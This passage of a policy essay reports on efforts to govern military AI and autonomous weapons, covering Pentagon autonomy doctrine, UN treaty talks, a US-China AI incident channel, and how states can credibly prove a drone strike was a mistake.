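In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterward. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide. Other documents suggest a move toward more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. According to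 the revised text, the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets by itself.

Some evidence also suggests that Pentagon teams don't always follow softer guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. These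 guidelines come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and ten projects are a small sample, some of them at an early stage. But if no one monitors a system after deployment, its owners could first learn of a fault from a country the system has hit.

The United States has tried to spread similar standards abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but neither Russia nor China had. Endorsing states undertake to test military AI, train its users to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. It should reduce errors if governments take it seriously, but it offers little help once a drone has crossed a border, because it doesn't commit a state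 to tell anyone when its weapon has gone wrong.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. Before the conference, a group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

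About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty but did not win consensus. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and on the last night negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

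The conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not take part.

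The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons aims mainly to protect civilians and keep people accountable for killing, and less to prevent wars between states. Some proposals would serve both aims. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict, which are also the most likely to hit something their owners never intended.

A treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would leave out most of the drones that have gone astray so far. A News notes that many military drones don't work this way. A typical long-range attack drone flies to preset coordinates, so if jamming sends it into an apartment block in a neighbouring country, its software has not selected that target. The treaty might cover the AI-guided Molniya that Ukraine says killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, depending on how negotiators treat a weapon whose software selected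 the tank after its crew had chosen the gas station.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". The dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

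Very little is public about how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the channel in New York on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said that the two countries were still establishing it and that either would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident.

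The channel seems to be meant for advanced AI models, judging by EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and no official has said that it covers drones. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had cyber incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

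An autonomous drone that sank a patrol boat would cause serious physical harm, so the two governments could choose to use the channel for such an incident. They would first have to settle the practical questions Triolo raises. Each government needs technical staff to handle reports and a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two must agree on a threshold for passing reports on. For weapons, the reports would have to come from the armed forces, which are more secretive than companies.

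A line also helps only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs, and China declined. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in a tense period but will last only if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information. An annual test with an invented incident would show whether officials on both sides know who should answer.

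### Whether a government can prove that it made a mistake

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that a state can lie. A government that ordered a strike can use the hotline to blame a malfunction, and can prepare its apology in advance. A government whose strike was a mistake may also not be believed. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton apologised and a senior diplomat went to Beijing to explain that planners had used the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Chinese officials called the explanation unconvincing.

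China's explanation for the balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 may have been partly true. China said that it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected the weather research claim, but General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer at the time, later said that high winds had probably carried it over the United States. If he was right, China told the truth about the route but lost most of the benefit by lying about the balloon's purpose. A government that wants others to believe that it made a mistake should probably say nothing false about anything else, even if that means admitting to espionage.

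Flight data is the strongest of the usual replies to the objection, because the victim can compare it with its own radar track. A state could still edit a log after the event. To make this harder, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggest in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a computer calculate a hash from each weapon's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The owner would deposit the hash with an international body and keep the records secret. In a dispute, the owner would open one record, and inspectors would check that it still matched the hash.

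This method was designed to prove that a human had controlled an attack, but it would also work for claims that a drone malfunctioned. Before a night's launches, an army could deposit the hash of each drone's planned route. If a drone then hit a barracks across the border, the army could disclose that one route and show that it led elsewhere. A government planning to lie could deposit a false route, but it would have to do so before the strike, and the drone's wreckage might contain the real coordinates. The army could also keep the other drones' routes secret, which answers part of the military's objection to sharing data.

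A prompt admission is weaker evidence, since a liar can be prompt too. But it commits the owner to details before the owner knows what the other side has found, which makes a false story risky. Delay clearly damages credibility. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting the mistake. Its investigators later said the mistake happened because the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to approach from another direction. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack but considered the Iranian account incomplete. Iran's explanation may have been largely true, but three days of denial had given people good reason to doubt it.

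The invented figures used earlier can illustrate the combined effect of these steps. One strike raised the victim's suspicion of a deliberate violation from 5% to 32%. Suppose an innocent owner has a 50% chance of admitting the strike within a day, and a guilty one has a 25% chance. A prompt admission then cuts suspicion to 19%. If the owner also hands over flight logs, which an innocent state does four times as often as a guilty one, suspicion falls to just under 6%, close to the original 5%. The real drop should be smaller, because the calculation treats the two steps as independent, and a government that had planned its deception well would do both.

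A state can pay compensation to express responsibility without settling who was at fault. In the 1996 settlement over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not admit legal liability. It also paid China $28 million for the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed. These payments don't prove that either attack was a mistake, since a rich state could also afford to pay for a deliberate one.

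The compensation therefore has to be high enough to make staged errors unprofitable. Suppose a deliberate strike is worth 15 to the attacker, in any unit, and the agreed compensation is 10. Four strikes disguised as malfunctions gain it 60 and cost 40. If the payment doubles with every strike in the same year, the four cost 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150, which is more than the attacker gains. An honest state with one malfunction a year still pays only 10. An honest state with unreliable drones pays far more, which gives it a reason to fix them or fly fewer, but also to deny that the fourth drone was its own. Negotiators could halve the payment for errors that the owner reports within a day and charge the full amount for those that investigators have to uncover.
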